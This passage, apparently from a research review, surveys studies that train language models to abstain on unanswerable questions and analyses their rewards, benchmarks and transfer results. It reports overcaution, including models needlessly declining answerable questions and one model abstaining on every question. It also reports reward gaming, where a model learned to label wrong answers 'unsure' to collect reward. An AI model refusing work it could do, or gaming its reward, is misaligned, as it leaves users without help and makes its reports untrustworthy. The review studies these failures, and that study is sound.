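Li and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter model on a different set of broken problems. Its F1 for abstention was 74.9 when the prompt invited it to abstain and 62.3 when it didn't, and they conclude that its abstention was mostly tied to the prompt. But a model with only the standard mathematics training dropped slightly more, from 72.5 to 58.6, so some dependence on the prompt exists even without abstention training.

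Wang and colleagues' results also suggest that including answerable trivia questions in training can help keep a model from learning to abstain on everything outside mathematics. A model that abstained on all of these questions would have lost most of the available reward. In one version of the training, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 33.7% to 41.2%, even though it gave no answer to about 40% of the questions, compared with almost none before. Its wrong answers fell from 65.9% to 18.8% of questions.

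### Rewarding a model for naming what is missing

The response "I don't know" alone gives little sign of why a model abstained. Liang and colleagues therefore trained Abstain-R1, a model with 3 billion parameters, to explain what is missing. In one of their examples, a problem defines a number $x$ and asks for $x^2 + y$, but never defines $y$. A good response would abstain and point this out. A model could also abstain but give an irrelevant reason, which would suggest that it hadn't found the fault.

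The training had two stages. First, the model imitated about 4,600 worked responses written by DeepSeek-V3, a larger model, to questions from several fields. Then it received reinforcement learning on SUM, with about 30% of the problems unanswerable. Apart from a reward for using the right format, the scoring worked as follows:

- On an answerable problem, a correct answer earned 1, a wrong answer 0 and "I don't know" −1.
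- On an unanswerable problem, "I don't know" earned 0.3, plus another 0.7 if a small checking model judged that the explanation matched a reference.

The penalty of −1 changes the earlier calculation. If a model expects the full reward for abstaining on a broken problem, abstaining pays only when

$$p > \frac{1+q}{2+q}.$$

For a problem with $q = 0.25$, the threshold rises from 20% to 56%. Even for a problem the model can't solve at all, the threshold is 50%.

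The table gives results on Abstain-Test for Abstain-R1 and several variants. A different model, o4-mini, judged the explanations.

| Version | Answerable: correct | Answerable: abstained | Unanswerable: abstained | Unanswerable: abstained with correct explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Original model with five examples in the prompt | 50.4% | 23.2% | 59.2% | 44.4% |
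| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| Trained without the imitation stage | 53.3% | 12.5% | 65.1% | 8.5% |
| Trained without the reward for explanations | 55.9% | 17.2% | 64.5% | 50.2% |
| Trained without the penalty for needless abstention | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |

Abstain-R1 abstained on 68.1% of the unanswerable questions and correctly explained the fault in about four-fifths of those cases. A correct explanation is better evidence than a bare "I don't know" that the model learned what it cannot answer, because a model that reacted only to odd wording would struggle to name the missing fact.

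But the version trained without the imitation stage, which is closest to Song and colleagues' method, abstained almost as often and gave a correct explanation only about one time in eight. It may have abstained for poor reasons, or a small model may need examples before it can explain itself in the expected form. A high abstention rate alone doesn't show that a model has found what is missing.

The reward for explanations made little difference. The model trained without it still explained about 78% of its abstentions correctly, compared with 81% for Abstain-R1, so most of that ability must have come from the imitation stage or the original model.

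The original model already had much of the ability to recognize unanswerable questions. Without any training, Liang and colleagues raised its abstention rate on these questions from 9.4% to 59.2% by putting five worked examples in its prompt, only one of them unanswerable. The model explained three-quarters of those abstentions correctly. It could often find the fault in a question once it had seen that pointing out a fault was an acceptable reply, so training on broken problems at least partly brings out an existing ability.

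The variant without a penalty scores an abstention on an answerable question as 0, the same as a wrong answer, as Song and colleagues did. It abstained on 36.2% of the answerable questions, compared with 20.4% for Abstain-R1. Song and colleagues' models might also have abstained too often outside mathematics, although they were trained with a smaller share of broken problems.

Liang and colleagues argue that Abstain-R1 keeps its performance on answerable questions because it answers more of them correctly than the original model did. But the version trained without unanswerable questions got 67.5% of them right, about 10 points more than Abstain-R1, so learning to abstain substantially reduced accuracy relative to that version.

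Abstain-R1 also improved on Abstain-QA, a multiple-choice benchmark that it hadn't trained on. It abstained on 40.1% of the unanswerable questions, up from 30.0% for the original model, while needless abstention rose only from 15.3% to 16.8%. These gains can't be attributed to SUM alone, because the imitation stage had already trained the model on examples of abstention from several other subjects.

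Liang and colleagues conclude that reliable abstention doesn't come automatically with size. On Abstain-Test, DeepSeek-R1, which is much larger than Abstain-R1, abstained on only 52.2% of the unanswerable questions, though its rate of needless abstention was lower (8.5% against 20.4%). In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) found a similar pattern when they tested 27 models on questions about the video game Minecraft. The unanswerable questions concerned features added after the available documentation. Larger models answered more accurately, but size had no significant association with how often a model correctly abstained.

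## Does abstention learned on one kind of question carry over to the questions people ask?

Song and colleagues' test on SelfAware could not detect false abstention because it left out the answerable questions. A full cross-distribution test would train a model on questions made one way, test it on questions that arose another way, and count both correct and false abstentions. The best test questions would come from people who wanted to know the answers.

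A test set can have natural questions, natural unanswerability, or both. A question is natural if somebody asked it to find something out. Its unanswerability is natural if nobody created it by editing the question or removing information. When a researcher pairs a real search query with a passage that lacks the answer, the question is natural but its unanswerability is not. The reverse is true of questions that volunteers write on request and that happen to have no answer.

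### Training on questions about dates

Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Silence Is Golden*, trained language models on TimeQA, which has more than 20,000 questions, each paired with a long document. The answers depend on a date. For example, the answer to "Who was the spouse of Anna Karina from 1968 to 1974?" is Pierre Fabre. The same question about 1966 to 1967 has no answer, but GPT-4o still named Fabre. In TimeQA's easier version, 12.4% of the training questions are unanswerable.

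The researchers used two training methods. In supervised finetuning, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters learned to reproduce the correct answer or the words "No Answer". For reinforcement learning, the 1.5-billion-parameter model first imitated reasoning written by OpenAI's o1 and then received rewards for its own responses.

They tested the models on 3,000 questions from SQuAD 2.0 and on altered versions of two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and HellaSwag. (HellaSwag asks for the most sensible continuation of a short text.) They deleted the correct choice from 12% of the multiple-choice questions and a wrong choice from the rest, leaving three options in each. None of these test sets is natural in either respect, so the experiment measures transfer from one artificial set to others.

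The table gives rates calculated from the reported counts, for models trained on the easier version of TimeQA. It combines the two multiple-choice tests.

| Model | SQuAD 2.0: correct abstention | SQuAD 2.0: false abstention | Multiple choice: correct abstention | Multiple choice: false abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, before training | 82.7% | 71.3% | 11.3% | 10.5% |
| 1.5B, supervised | 68.7% | 45.3% | 14.8% | 8.4% |
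| 1.5B, reinforcement | 0.7% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 0.1% |
| 7B, before training | 12.6% | 1.3% | 5.0% | 3.0% |
| 7B, supervised | 69.4% | 22.5% | 15.6% | 6.4% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that abstention is hard to generalise. They also describe "consistent improvements" in correct abstention after supervised training, but on SQuAD 2.0 the 1.5B model correctly abstained less often after training than before. It had initially abstained on most questions, whether or not they were answerable. Its false abstentions fell even more than its correct ones, so the drop in correct abstentions doesn't mean it got worse.

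A measure from signal detection theory helps to separate a change in willingness to abstain from a change in the ability to tell the questions apart. If $H$ is the rate of correct abstention and $F$ the rate of false abstention, then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where $z$ converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. A model that abstains equally often on both kinds of question has a $d'$ of zero. Under the usual assumptions, $d'$ stays the same if a model only becomes readier to abstain.

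On SQuAD 2.0, supervised training raised $d'$ from 0.38 to 0.61 for the 1.5B model and from 1.08 to 1.26 for the 7B model. The 7B model became only slightly better at distinguishing unanswerable questions from answerable ones, so its jump from 12.6% to 69.4% came mostly from a lower threshold for abstaining.

The model trained with reinforcement learning had the opposite problem. On TimeQA's easier test, it abstained on 123 of 322 unanswerable questions (38%) and on 228 of 2,544 answerable ones (9%). On SQuAD 2.0, it abstained on 11 of 1,531 unanswerable questions (0.7%). One of the unanswerable questions it did answer asks which country "no longer uses the Bowl of Hygieia" as a symbol of pharmacy. The passage says only that the Netherlands often uses it, but the model answered "Netherlands".

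The reward may be partly responsible. A perfect answer earned 2 points, one for matching exactly and one for sharing the right words, while a correct abstention earned only 1. Suppose again that a model gives a question probability $p$ of being unanswerable and would answer it correctly with probability $q$ if it were answerable. Ignoring partial credit, abstaining pays only when

$$p > \frac{2q}{1+2q}.$$

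For $q = 0.5$, the threshold is 50%, compared with 33% under Song and colleagues' reward. Partial credit for answers that share some words with the correct one raises the threshold further.

Zhou and colleagues also trained a model on a set in which half the questions were unanswerable. It abstained on every question in the TimeQA test, including all 2,544 answerable ones. They suggest that always abstaining is easier to learn than working out the answers. Song and colleagues' models lost accuracy when half of their training problems were broken, but they did not start abstaining on everything.

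### A broader test of abstention

AbstentionBench, the collection by Kirichenko and colleagues, covers many more kinds of question. It combines 20 datasets with a total of about 35,000 questions, and groups them into six scenarios:

- **Answer unknown:** nobody has an agreed answer.
- **False premise:** the question assumes something untrue.
- **Stale:** the answer may have changed since the model's training.
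- **Subjective:** the answer depends on a person's views or experience.
- **Underspecified context:** the passage or problem leaves out a necessary detail.
- **Underspecified intent:** the asker's meaning is unclear.

The researchers tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores don't describe today's leading chatbots. The models' average rates of correct abstention ranged from 43% to 71%, but rates varied much more between datasets. Some models were nearly perfect on a set of questions about future events and unsolved problems, while some almost never abstained on MediQ, a set of medical questions from which the researchers had removed all patient information. A model's score on one kind of unanswerable question therefore poorly predicts its score on another.

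False abstention seems to have been uncommon, since on most datasets nearly all of the models' abstentions were on questions that called for one. Another language model judged whether each response was an abstention and agreed with human annotators 88% of the time. Its instructions included whether the tested model should have abstained, which may have biased some of its judgements.

AbstentionBench also offers indirect evidence from Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers released a version after each stage of training. Supervised finetuning and then training on people's preferences improved abstention in most scenarios. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the average abstention rate rose from 49% to 67%. But abstention got worse on questions with underspecified context, and Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training data contained few questions of that kind. If so, what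 the models learned from other kinds of unanswerable question did not carry over to one that was rare in training.

AbstentionBench also warns of leakage between training and test data. Seven of its question sets come from CoCoNot, a collection of mostly machine-written prompts that a model shouldn't simply go along with. Tülu's training data included CoCoNot's training portion, so some of Tülu's improvement may come from test questions that resemble that data. The warning also covers the OLMo models. One way to check would be to leave out CoCoNot and report the remaining datasets separately, because each scenario's average can mix invented questions with ones people really asked.

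Training that didn't emphasize abstention had a much broader effect. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary chat models they came from. The reasoning models had received further training focused on reasoning problems with clear answers. Average abstention across all the datasets fell from 66% to 46% for DeepSeek's model and from 71% to 43% for the other, s1.1. A habit of answering seems to spread easily to other kinds of question. This fits the TimeQA results, where the tendency to abstain changed far more than the ability to tell which questions had answers.

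Kirichenko and colleagues considered including Natural Questions but left it out because many of its "unanswerable" queries can be answered without the accompanying Wikipedia page. The label means only that the page lacks the answer, so a correct and useful answer from a chatbot's memory would count as a failure to abstain. Researchers who want to test chatbots on real questions therefore can't simply reuse the labels from older reading tests.

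### Training on many kinds at once

If abstention transfers poorly, developers could train models on more kinds of unanswerable question. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) trained four small reasoning models on questions from AbstentionBench and QuestBench. The QuestBench questions are grade-school mathematics problems with one necessary value removed, and the researchers paired them with the complete originals. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable.

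They had found that models often mention the missing information within roughly the first quarter of their reasoning on unanswerable questions, but then keep going. Their reward therefore penalises whatever a model writes after noticing the gap. If the reasoning has $n$ sentences and sentence $k$ is the first to mention missing information, the reward is

$$r = 0.5 + 0.5a - 0.5\,\frac{n-k}{n},$$

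where $a$ is 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise. There is no penalty if the model never mentions missing information. A model that notices the gap in sentence 5, writes 15 more sentences and then abstains correctly earns 0.625. If it abstains after one more sentence, it earns about 0.92.

On average, models trained with this reward abstained correctly 17.5 percentage points more often than the original models (the figure in the abstract is 14.7%). Their accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points, and their reasoning became 44% shorter.

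But the penalty for extra reasoning didn't cause the increase in abstention. On AbstentionBench, a plain reward for correct responses raised the abstention rate of the 4-billion-parameter models more than the new reward did. On subjective and false-premise questions, the rate rose from 46% to 73% with the plain reward and to 61% with the new one. On the answerable questions in those categories, accuracy rose from 64% to 66% with the new reward but fell to 56% with the plain one.

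On the matched mathematics problems, the three smaller models' accuracy on complete problems fell from 92–95% early in training with the new reward to 72–76% at the end. Over the same period, abstention on incomplete problems rose by about 5 points for two of the models and fell by 4 for the third. The figures don't separate needless abstentions from wrong answers, so it's unclear how much of the fall in accuracy came from each. In another comparison, one of these models abstained on 18.4% of answerable questions.

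The test questions were new to the models but came from the same two collections as the training questions. The experiment therefore shows that training on a mixture improves performance on that mixture, but not how the models would handle a kind of question missing from it. The prompts in both training and testing also warned that a question might lack information. Wang and colleagues' models stopped abstaining altogether without an instruction to abstain, and these models might similarly depend on the warning.

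### False premises people invent and false premises people believe

Questions with false premises allow a fairly direct comparison between synthetic and natural questions, because researchers have collected both. *Won't Get Fooled Again* (2023) introduced FalseQA, for which annotators made up questions with false premises and explained what was wrong with each. One tricky question the paper cites is "When will the cow be alive again?"

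The annotators then turned each unanswerable question into a sound one, changing as little as possible. This reverses the procedure in SQuAD 2.0, where crowdworkers wrote unanswerable questions to resemble answerable ones, so any traces of editing would be in the answerable questions.

After training on FalseQA along with general questions, a model recognised 86.7% of the false-premise questions and wrongly objected to only 1.4% of the general ones. The low rate of wrong objections is reassuring for everyday use, but general questions may look quite different from FalseQA's, so the model could have achieved it partly by recognising the style of a trick question. The repaired questions are a harder test of false abstention.

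For *CREPE*, Yu, Min and colleagues (2022) collected natural questions instead, because they thought deliberately written ones would differ significantly. They labelled 8,466 questions from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. About a quarter contained a false presupposition.

For example, one person asked, "How exactly is current stored in power plants?" Power plants don't store it, because the grid continually balances supply and demand. Another person asked what uses the 70 gigabytes that seem to be missing from a one-terabyte hard disk. Nothing does, because the advertised and displayed capacities are in different units.

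A model has to know something about electricity or computers to spot these mistakes, whereas common sense is enough for the dead cow example. Many of the false beliefs in CREPE are also only implied. In a sample of 50 questions, 22% relied on an unstated false property and another 22% on a false relationship between facts, usually a causal one.

CREPE's labels are less certain than FalseQA's because nobody wrote the questions to have false premises. Annotators judged whether a premise was false mainly from the most popular reply to the question. Another team that used the same forum found false premises in only 10% of questions, because it didn't count premises that the reply partly rejected. Even a very good model would therefore disagree with some of CREPE's labels.

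A question's wording is a much weaker clue to its label in CREPE than in SelfAware. Wagner trained a simple classifier on the words in each question, and its AUROC was 0.87 on SelfAware but only 0.59 on CREPE (0.5 is chance). The sound and unsound questions in CREPE come from the same forum and period. A model that had learned to object to odd-sounding questions would therefore get little help from the wording there.

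Apparently no one has published results for a model trained on FalseQA and tested on CREPE, or the reverse. This would be the most direct comparison of invented and natural false premises.

Related results hint at what such a test might find. Wagner trained probes on models' internal activations for SelfAware questions, and the probes scored between 0.65 and 0.70 on CREPE, so some of what they learned carried over. But a probe can detect a signal that the model doesn't use when it responds. When Wagner told a model to check each question's premises, it objected to sound and false ones alike, with 57% false challenges. Training on FalseQA could have the same effect on natural questions, so a test would also need to count objections to questions with sound premises.

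Kirichenko and colleagues' results give a weaker hint. Although GPT-4o abstained slightly more often than o1 on average, o1 did better on both CoCoNot's written false premises and (QA)², a set of real search queries with doubtful assumptions. The same ability may help with both sets, but this is only one pair of models.

### Questions for a household robot

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, collected questions from people who weren't trying to write unanswerable ones. Fifty non-experts watched videos filmed by a camera moving through rooms, and each wrote ten questions for a robot that had seen the same scenes. Two trained annotators tried to answer the questions from the videos, and a third settled disagreements. The annotators judged that 32.4% of the 500 questions called for abstention.

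The questions in this set are naturally unanswerable, but they are only partly natural as questions because participants wrote them on request. Many of the problems came from ordinary vagueness. Participants with less formal education tended to write more ambiguous questions, and older participants often left out details.

Wu and colleagues used these 500 questions to estimate how common the problem is and to identify five types of unanswerable question, but not to test models. Their benchmark, AbstainEQA, pairs 1,636 new unanswerable questions, which annotators wrote across the five types, with 1,636 answerable questions from an earlier dataset. The study therefore doesn't show whether models do better on the annotators' questions than on the survey questions.

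The benchmark does show what finetuning taught a model about the written questions. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which accepts images and text, and for a simple classifier based on word frequencies. The false-abstention rates are calculated from the reported accuracy.

| System | Correct abstention | False abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.9% | 7.8% |
| Finetuned with the correct images | 83.3% | 10.2% |
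| Finetuned with randomised images | 83.3% | 11.4% |
| Finetuned with text only | 86.1% | 13.1% |
| Word-frequency classifier | 85.1% | 13.3% |

Finetuning raised correct abstention from 27% to 83%. But the model did almost as well with randomised or missing images, even though a robot usually has to see a room to know whether it can answer a question about it. A word-frequency classifier also did almost as well, so a question's wording was nearly always enough to predict its label.

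Wu and colleagues also asked the finetuned model the same question about different rooms. "What shape is the mirror?" has an answer if the room has one mirror, but is ambiguous if it has several. The model gave the same response in both cases. This is good evidence of a shortcut, because whether the question had a clear answer depended on the room.

The model might well do worse on the survey questions, where both the answerable and unanswerable ones come from the same 50 people and should differ less in style. Wu and colleagues already have the questions and labels to test this.

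### Which transfers researchers have tested

The table below pairs training sources with test sources. "Tested" marks a transfer result, "own" means the training and test questions come from the same dataset, and a dash means no separate result is known for that pairing. Tsvilodub and colleagues' mixture and AbstainEQA have no columns because those studies did not test their trained abstention on an outside source.

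Three test sets, SelfAware, Natural Questions and CREPE, consist wholly or mostly of natural questions that were not deliberately made unanswerable. Transfer results exist for only three pairings of a training set with one of these test sets. Two tested small encoders on Natural Questions, and the third is Song and colleagues' test on SelfAware. Li and colleagues also tested SUM-trained models on AbstentionBench, but the overall scores combine natural and synthetic questions.

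| Test source | What is natural | Trained on SQuAD 2.0 | Trained on SQuAD AGent | Trained on SUM | Trained on TimeQA | Trained on FalseQA | Trained on CREPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | Neither | Own | Tested | – | Tested | – | – |
| SQuAD AGent | Neither | Tested | Own | – | – | – | – |
| ACE-whQA | Neither | Tested | – | – | – | – | – |
| Altered MMLU and HellaSwag | Neither | – | – | – | Tested | – | – |
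| FalseQA | Neither | – | – | – | – | Own | – |
| Robot survey | Unanswerability | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| AbstentionBench | Both, in some datasets | – | – | Tested | – | – | – |
| SelfAware | Both, for most unanswerable questions | – | – | Tested, unanswerable only | – | – | – |
| Natural Questions | Both | Tested | Tested | – | – | – | – |
| CREPE | Both | – | – | – | – | – | Own |

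## Can a model learn its own limits from the questions it gets wrong?

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) uses two questions that look alike but pose different problems. "How long is the typical lifespan of Leogoteo in the wild?" has no answer because Leogoteo does not exist. "Where was Blaine Willenborg born?" has an answer, Miami, but one of the paper's models said New York. A model could learn to reject every question about an invented animal and still make up birthplaces.

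A model can't learn its own limits directly from datasets such as SQuAD 2.0 and SUM, because each question has the same label whichever model is being trained. A model can also learn from them to abstain on questions it could answer. Thakur and colleagues tested two models that had learned to abstain whenever the documents supplied with a question didn't state the answer. On their Minecraft benchmark, which also accepts answers from a model's own knowledge, the training lowered answer accuracy from 49.1% to 22.7% for the smaller model and from 57.9% to 24.5% for the larger one.

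### Letting the model's mistakes set the labels

R-Tuning takes the labels from the model itself. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes it as broadly adopted, and most later methods start from the same steps:

1. Ask the model every question in an ordinary training set once.
2. Separate the questions it got right from those it got wrong.
3. Add "I am sure" to the correct answer for the first group and "I am unsure" for the second. In another version, a phrase such as "The answer is unknown" replaces the answer to each question in the second group.
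4. Finetune the model on the result.

Nobody edits a question, so there are no traces of editing for the model to find.

Zhang and colleagues tested the replacement version on ParaRel, a set of short factual questions such as "Which country is Georgi Parvanov a citizen of?" They trained on 15 of its 31 domains and tested on new questions from those domains and the other 16. The table gives results for LLaMA-7B. The last column, calculated from the reported figures, is the share of questions the original model answered correctly but the trained model declined.

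| Test questions | Answered | Correct when answered | False abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same 15 domains | 44.1% | 86.0% | 16% |
| Other 16 domains | 28.1% | 69.5% | 49% |

In the unfamiliar domains, the trained model needlessly declined about half of the questions the original model had answered correctly. But some ability to tell known from unknown questions did carry over. The original model had been right on 63% of the questions the trained model answered and on only about 23% of those it declined.

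Zhang and colleagues call this ability a "meta-skill", partly because models trained on five datasets at once ranked their answers better on a sixth, HaluEval. They also report that R-Tuning made LLaMA-7B decline 95% to 99% of the unanswerable questions in FalseQA, SelfAware and NEC, a set about invented concepts such as the Leogoteo. But they tested only the unanswerable questions, as Song and colleagues later did. A method that makes a model decline 72% of ordinary questions from unfamiliar domains would probably do well on that test anyway.

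### Rewarding agreement between answers

*Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025) uses reinforcement learning instead of fixed labels. The model answers each question ten times and adds "sure" or "unsure" to each answer. A second model groups the answers that mean the same thing. "Sure" earns a point if the answer's group has five or more answers, and "unsure" earns a point if it has fewer. At test time, "unsure" counts as an abstention.

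Correct answers also earn a reward, with four times the weight. When the researchers removed this reward, the model abstained on almost everything, because it could still earn reward by giving low-confidence wrong answers and labeling them "unsure".

They trained Llama3-8B-Instruct on ParaRel and tested it on three other sets: trivia, real Google searches and science exam questions. All the questions have answers, so the tests concern only what the model knows. "Reliability" combines two F1 scores, one for still answering questions the original model knew and one for abstaining on questions it got wrong.

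| Test set | Original accuracy | Accuracy, R-Tuning | Accuracy, new reward | Reliability, R-Tuning | Reliability, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 48.8 | 40.5 | 59.4 | 79.0 | 74.3 |
| TriviaQA | 68.4 | 26.3 | 61.7 | 49.5 | 70.8 |
| Natural Questions | 37.1 | 10.8 | 21.7 | 43.5 | 61.3 |
| SciQ | 65.3 | 14.6 | 52.4 | 39.5 | 62.3 |

R-Tuning was more reliable on ParaRel, but its reliability fell sharply on every other dataset. Judging by its scores, it declined about half or more of the TriviaQA questions that the original model had answered correctly, compared with at most about a quarter for the model trained with the new reward.

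The new reward, which scores individual answers, explains only a small part of this improvement. An and Xu also trained one model by imitation, using a single overall uncertainty score per question, and another by reinforcement learning on the same data. Reliability on TriviaQA was 47.7 with imitation and 65.0 with reinforcement learning, so most of the improvement came before they added the new reward. The reinforcement learning versions also write out an answer before judging it, which could itself help a model notice that it is guessing.

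A model can also answer consistently without knowing the right answer. In a later study, a small Qwen model answered five differently worded questions about how much of the universe's matter is dark matter, twice each. It said 27% all ten times. The correct figure is about 85% (27% is dark matter's share of all mass and energy). Under An and Xu's rule, a model this consistent would earn the full confidence reward for a wrong answer.

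### Leaving out the borderline questions

Testing a model only once on each question gives noisy labels. If a model answers a question correctly half the time, R-Tuning is equally likely to teach it the answer or "I don't know". A model can also make a lucky guess, or know the answer but put it in the wrong format.

An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, tried to remove these cases with a method called GeoDe. They asked the model 10,000 TriviaQA questions and trained a probe to predict from the model's internal activations whether its answer would be right. They then ran the probe on the remaining training questions and kept the 25% on which the probe was most confident. From these, the model learned to answer the questions the probe classed as known and to say "I don't know" to the rest.

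With Llama3-8B-Instruct, GeoDe raised reliability from R-Tuning's 74.4 to 77.1 on TriviaQA, from 58.7 to 64.0 on Natural Questions and from 63.5 to 68.3 on SciQ. With Qwen3-8B, the gains were between 0.5 and 3 points. A simpler filter, which kept only questions the model got right in all ten tries or wrong in all ten, did nearly as well on Qwen. It scored 76.2 on TriviaQA, compared with 75.0 for R-Tuning and 77.6 for GeoDe.

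The R-Tuning scores in this study may matter more than GeoDe's. R-Tuning scored 63.5 on SciQ when another study trained the same Llama model on TriviaQA, but only 39.5 when An and Xu trained it on ParaRel. The gap is large, although the two studies judged answers differently, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. ParaRel's questions cover a few dozen relations in a fixed style, while trivia questions vary much more. A model trained on ParaRel may have learned to decline any question that didn't look like a ParaRel question it knew.

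False abstention is easiest to work out from another test, where every question came with a passage containing the answer. The original model still got 28.8% of these questions wrong. The last two columns are calculated from the reported scores.

| Method | Correct answers | False abstention | Abstained where the original model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.2% | – | – |
| R-Tuning | 61.0% | 19% | 47% |
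| GeoDe, probe reads the question | 51.5% | 31% | 59% |
| GeoDe, probe reads question and answer | 55.8% | 23% | 65% |

When the probe used only the question, GeoDe mostly made the model abstain more often. When the probe also used the model's answer, correct abstention rose by 18 points and false abstention by only about 4, so the model did get better at telling which questions it could answer. An and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of training can make a model refuse questions it could previously answer, and they leave that problem unsolved.

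### New labels, new shortcuts

Labels based on a model's own mistakes remove editing traces, but other features, such as a question's subject, can also predict mistakes. Suppose a model knows the answers to 90% of 500 geography questions and 10% of 500 chemistry questions. If it answers every geography question and abstains on every chemistry question, it makes the right choice 900 times out of 1,000, even though it can't tell which chemistry questions it knows.

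General difficulty is another possible cue. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the questions that their smaller models had got right and wrong. In 13 of 15 comparisons, its answers varied more on the questions that the smaller model had got wrong. So questions that are hard for one model are largely hard for other models too, and a model trained with R-Tuning could be learning to recognize general difficulty. Training a model on a different model's mistakes would test this. If that worked just as well, the model would have learned which questions are hard but little about its own limits.

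A familiar name can also lead a model to answer a question it should refuse. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work which found that models refuse by default, and that internal features marking a known entity switch the refusal off. When those features misfire, the model makes up an answer. Refusing by default is sensible, but a model can recognise a footballer's name without having learned his birth date.

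The same cue may also lead models to confuse not knowing an answer with being asked a defective question. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026), researchers pushed a model's activations in a direction associated with unknown entities. Out of 400 questions, statements of uncertainty rose from 52 to 116, and claims that the entity or premise was invalid rose from 43 to 105. The signal can evidently produce both responses, though such a strong push doesn't show that the model normally relies on it. *PhantomBench* (2026) likewise found that how models handle nonexistent concepts reliably predicts how they handle rare real ones.

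This could explain why Qwen3-8B, after GeoDe training, declined 94.5% of questions about invented entities but only 67.6% of FalseQA's questions, which put familiar things in false relations. An and colleagues suggest that familiar names give the model an illusion of knowledge. GeoDe's filter might even strengthen a shortcut, because it keeps only the questions on which a probe is most confident, and those could be the ones with very famous or very obscure names. The paper doesn't test for this. A good first test would compare known and unknown facts about the same person.

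### Asking the declined questions again

Testing whether abstention tracks knowledge requires finding out what the model would have answered. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) took questions that models had answered with "Unknown" and asked them again without that option. The models got about 66% right, compared with 50% for guessing. If they guessed whenever they didn't know, they knew the answer to about a third of the questions they had declined. When asked why they had abstained, their explanations cited the question rather than their own ability in at least 94.6% of cases.

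Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, turned this idea into a general measure, the Refusal Index. The model may answer or decline each question in the first pass, then gets the declined questions again with an instruction to always answer. Suppose it answers 600 of 1,000 questions in the first pass and gets 450 right. In the second pass, it gets 100 of the 400 declined questions right. It could therefore have answered 550 questions correctly but declined 100 of them, so its false abstention rate is 18%.

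That rate would change if a prompt made the model more cautious, so Pan and colleagues estimate something that should stay put. They assume that each question has two hidden scores, one for how inclined the model is to decline it and one for how likely the model is to get it wrong. The scores follow a two-dimensional bell curve with correlation $\rho$, and a model declines, or errs, when the relevant score passes a threshold. They find the $\rho$ that best reproduces the four counts and convert it to a rank correlation:

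$$\text{Refusal Index} = \frac{6}{\pi}\arcsin\left(\frac{\rho}{2}\right).$$

A value of 0 means declining is unrelated to being wrong, and 1 means the model is always more inclined to decline the questions it is more likely to get wrong. The example above gives about 0.69.

Pan and colleagues tested five models with four prompts that encouraged different amounts of caution. The index varied by about 9% of its average, compared with 19% to 47% for the usual measures, although it varied by 23% for Gemma-3-12B. Across 16 models, accuracy explained about a quarter of the differences in the index, so a model that knows more isn't necessarily much better at recognising what it doesn't know.

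The index also distinguishes between a model not knowing an answer and a passage not containing one. Five models averaged 0.48 on questions about Wikipedia facts. The average was 0.32 when the researchers mixed in an equal number of questions whose passages no longer contained the answer, and 0.24 when the added questions had contradictory passages instead.

The two-pass test has an advantage over the reliability score in the training studies because its second pass tests the trained model itself. The reliability score defines "known" by what the original model could answer, but finetuning can change what a model can answer. An and Xu's model got better at ParaRel during training, so the original model's answers no longer showed what the trained model knew.

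But the index doesn't show why refusal correlates with error. The model that abstains on all chemistry questions would score about 0.95, far above any of those averages, yet within chemistry its refusals would give no information about which questions it would get wrong. Computing the index separately for each subject, or for questions about equally famous people, would expose a rule like that. Pan and colleagues also note that the index needs larger datasets than accuracy does, which limits how finely one can divide the questions.

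### Training only on what the model already knows

Ordinary finetuning may teach models to state things they don't know, because the training answers can contain facts the models never learned. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) removed such facts from 3,467 ordinary chat examples before using the examples to train Qwen3-4B-Base.

The Recall Rewrite method breaks each response into single claims. For every claim that requires knowledge, a helper model writes five questions, and Qwen answers each twice. A claim counts as known if at least two of the questions get an answer that supports it and no more than two get an answer that contradicts it. The helper model then rewrites the response without the unknown claims. If too little is left, it writes a refusal instead, as it did in 302 examples.

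These labels are also noisy. One claim was that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596. Nine of Qwen's ten answers gave the right year, but three named the wrong city, so the claim was removed. About 5% of the removed claims were supported by at least six of the ten answers.

The trained model refused to write 252 of 500 short biographies, compared with 4 after standard training. The share of its claims that were correct rose from 36.0% to 56.2%, though the number of correct claims halved. Almost all the refusals were about people for whom the standard model had made things up, as we would expect if the model's refusals depended on what it knew.

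Becker and colleagues also tested three kinds of defective question that the method hadn't targeted: FalseQA's false premises, NEC's invented concepts, and RefuNQ, which replaces nouns in real search questions with made-up ones. Half the questions in each test were answerable. Recall is the share of unanswerable questions that the model refused, and precision is the share of its refusals that were for unanswerable questions. The false abstention rates are calculated from those two figures. Each cell gives the result for standard training first, then for Recall Rewrite.

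| Test | Recall | Precision | False abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | 56.6% → 64.1% | 83.1% → 74.0% | 12% → 23% |
| NEC | 43.9% → 66.3% | 79.0% → 71.4% | 12% → 27% |
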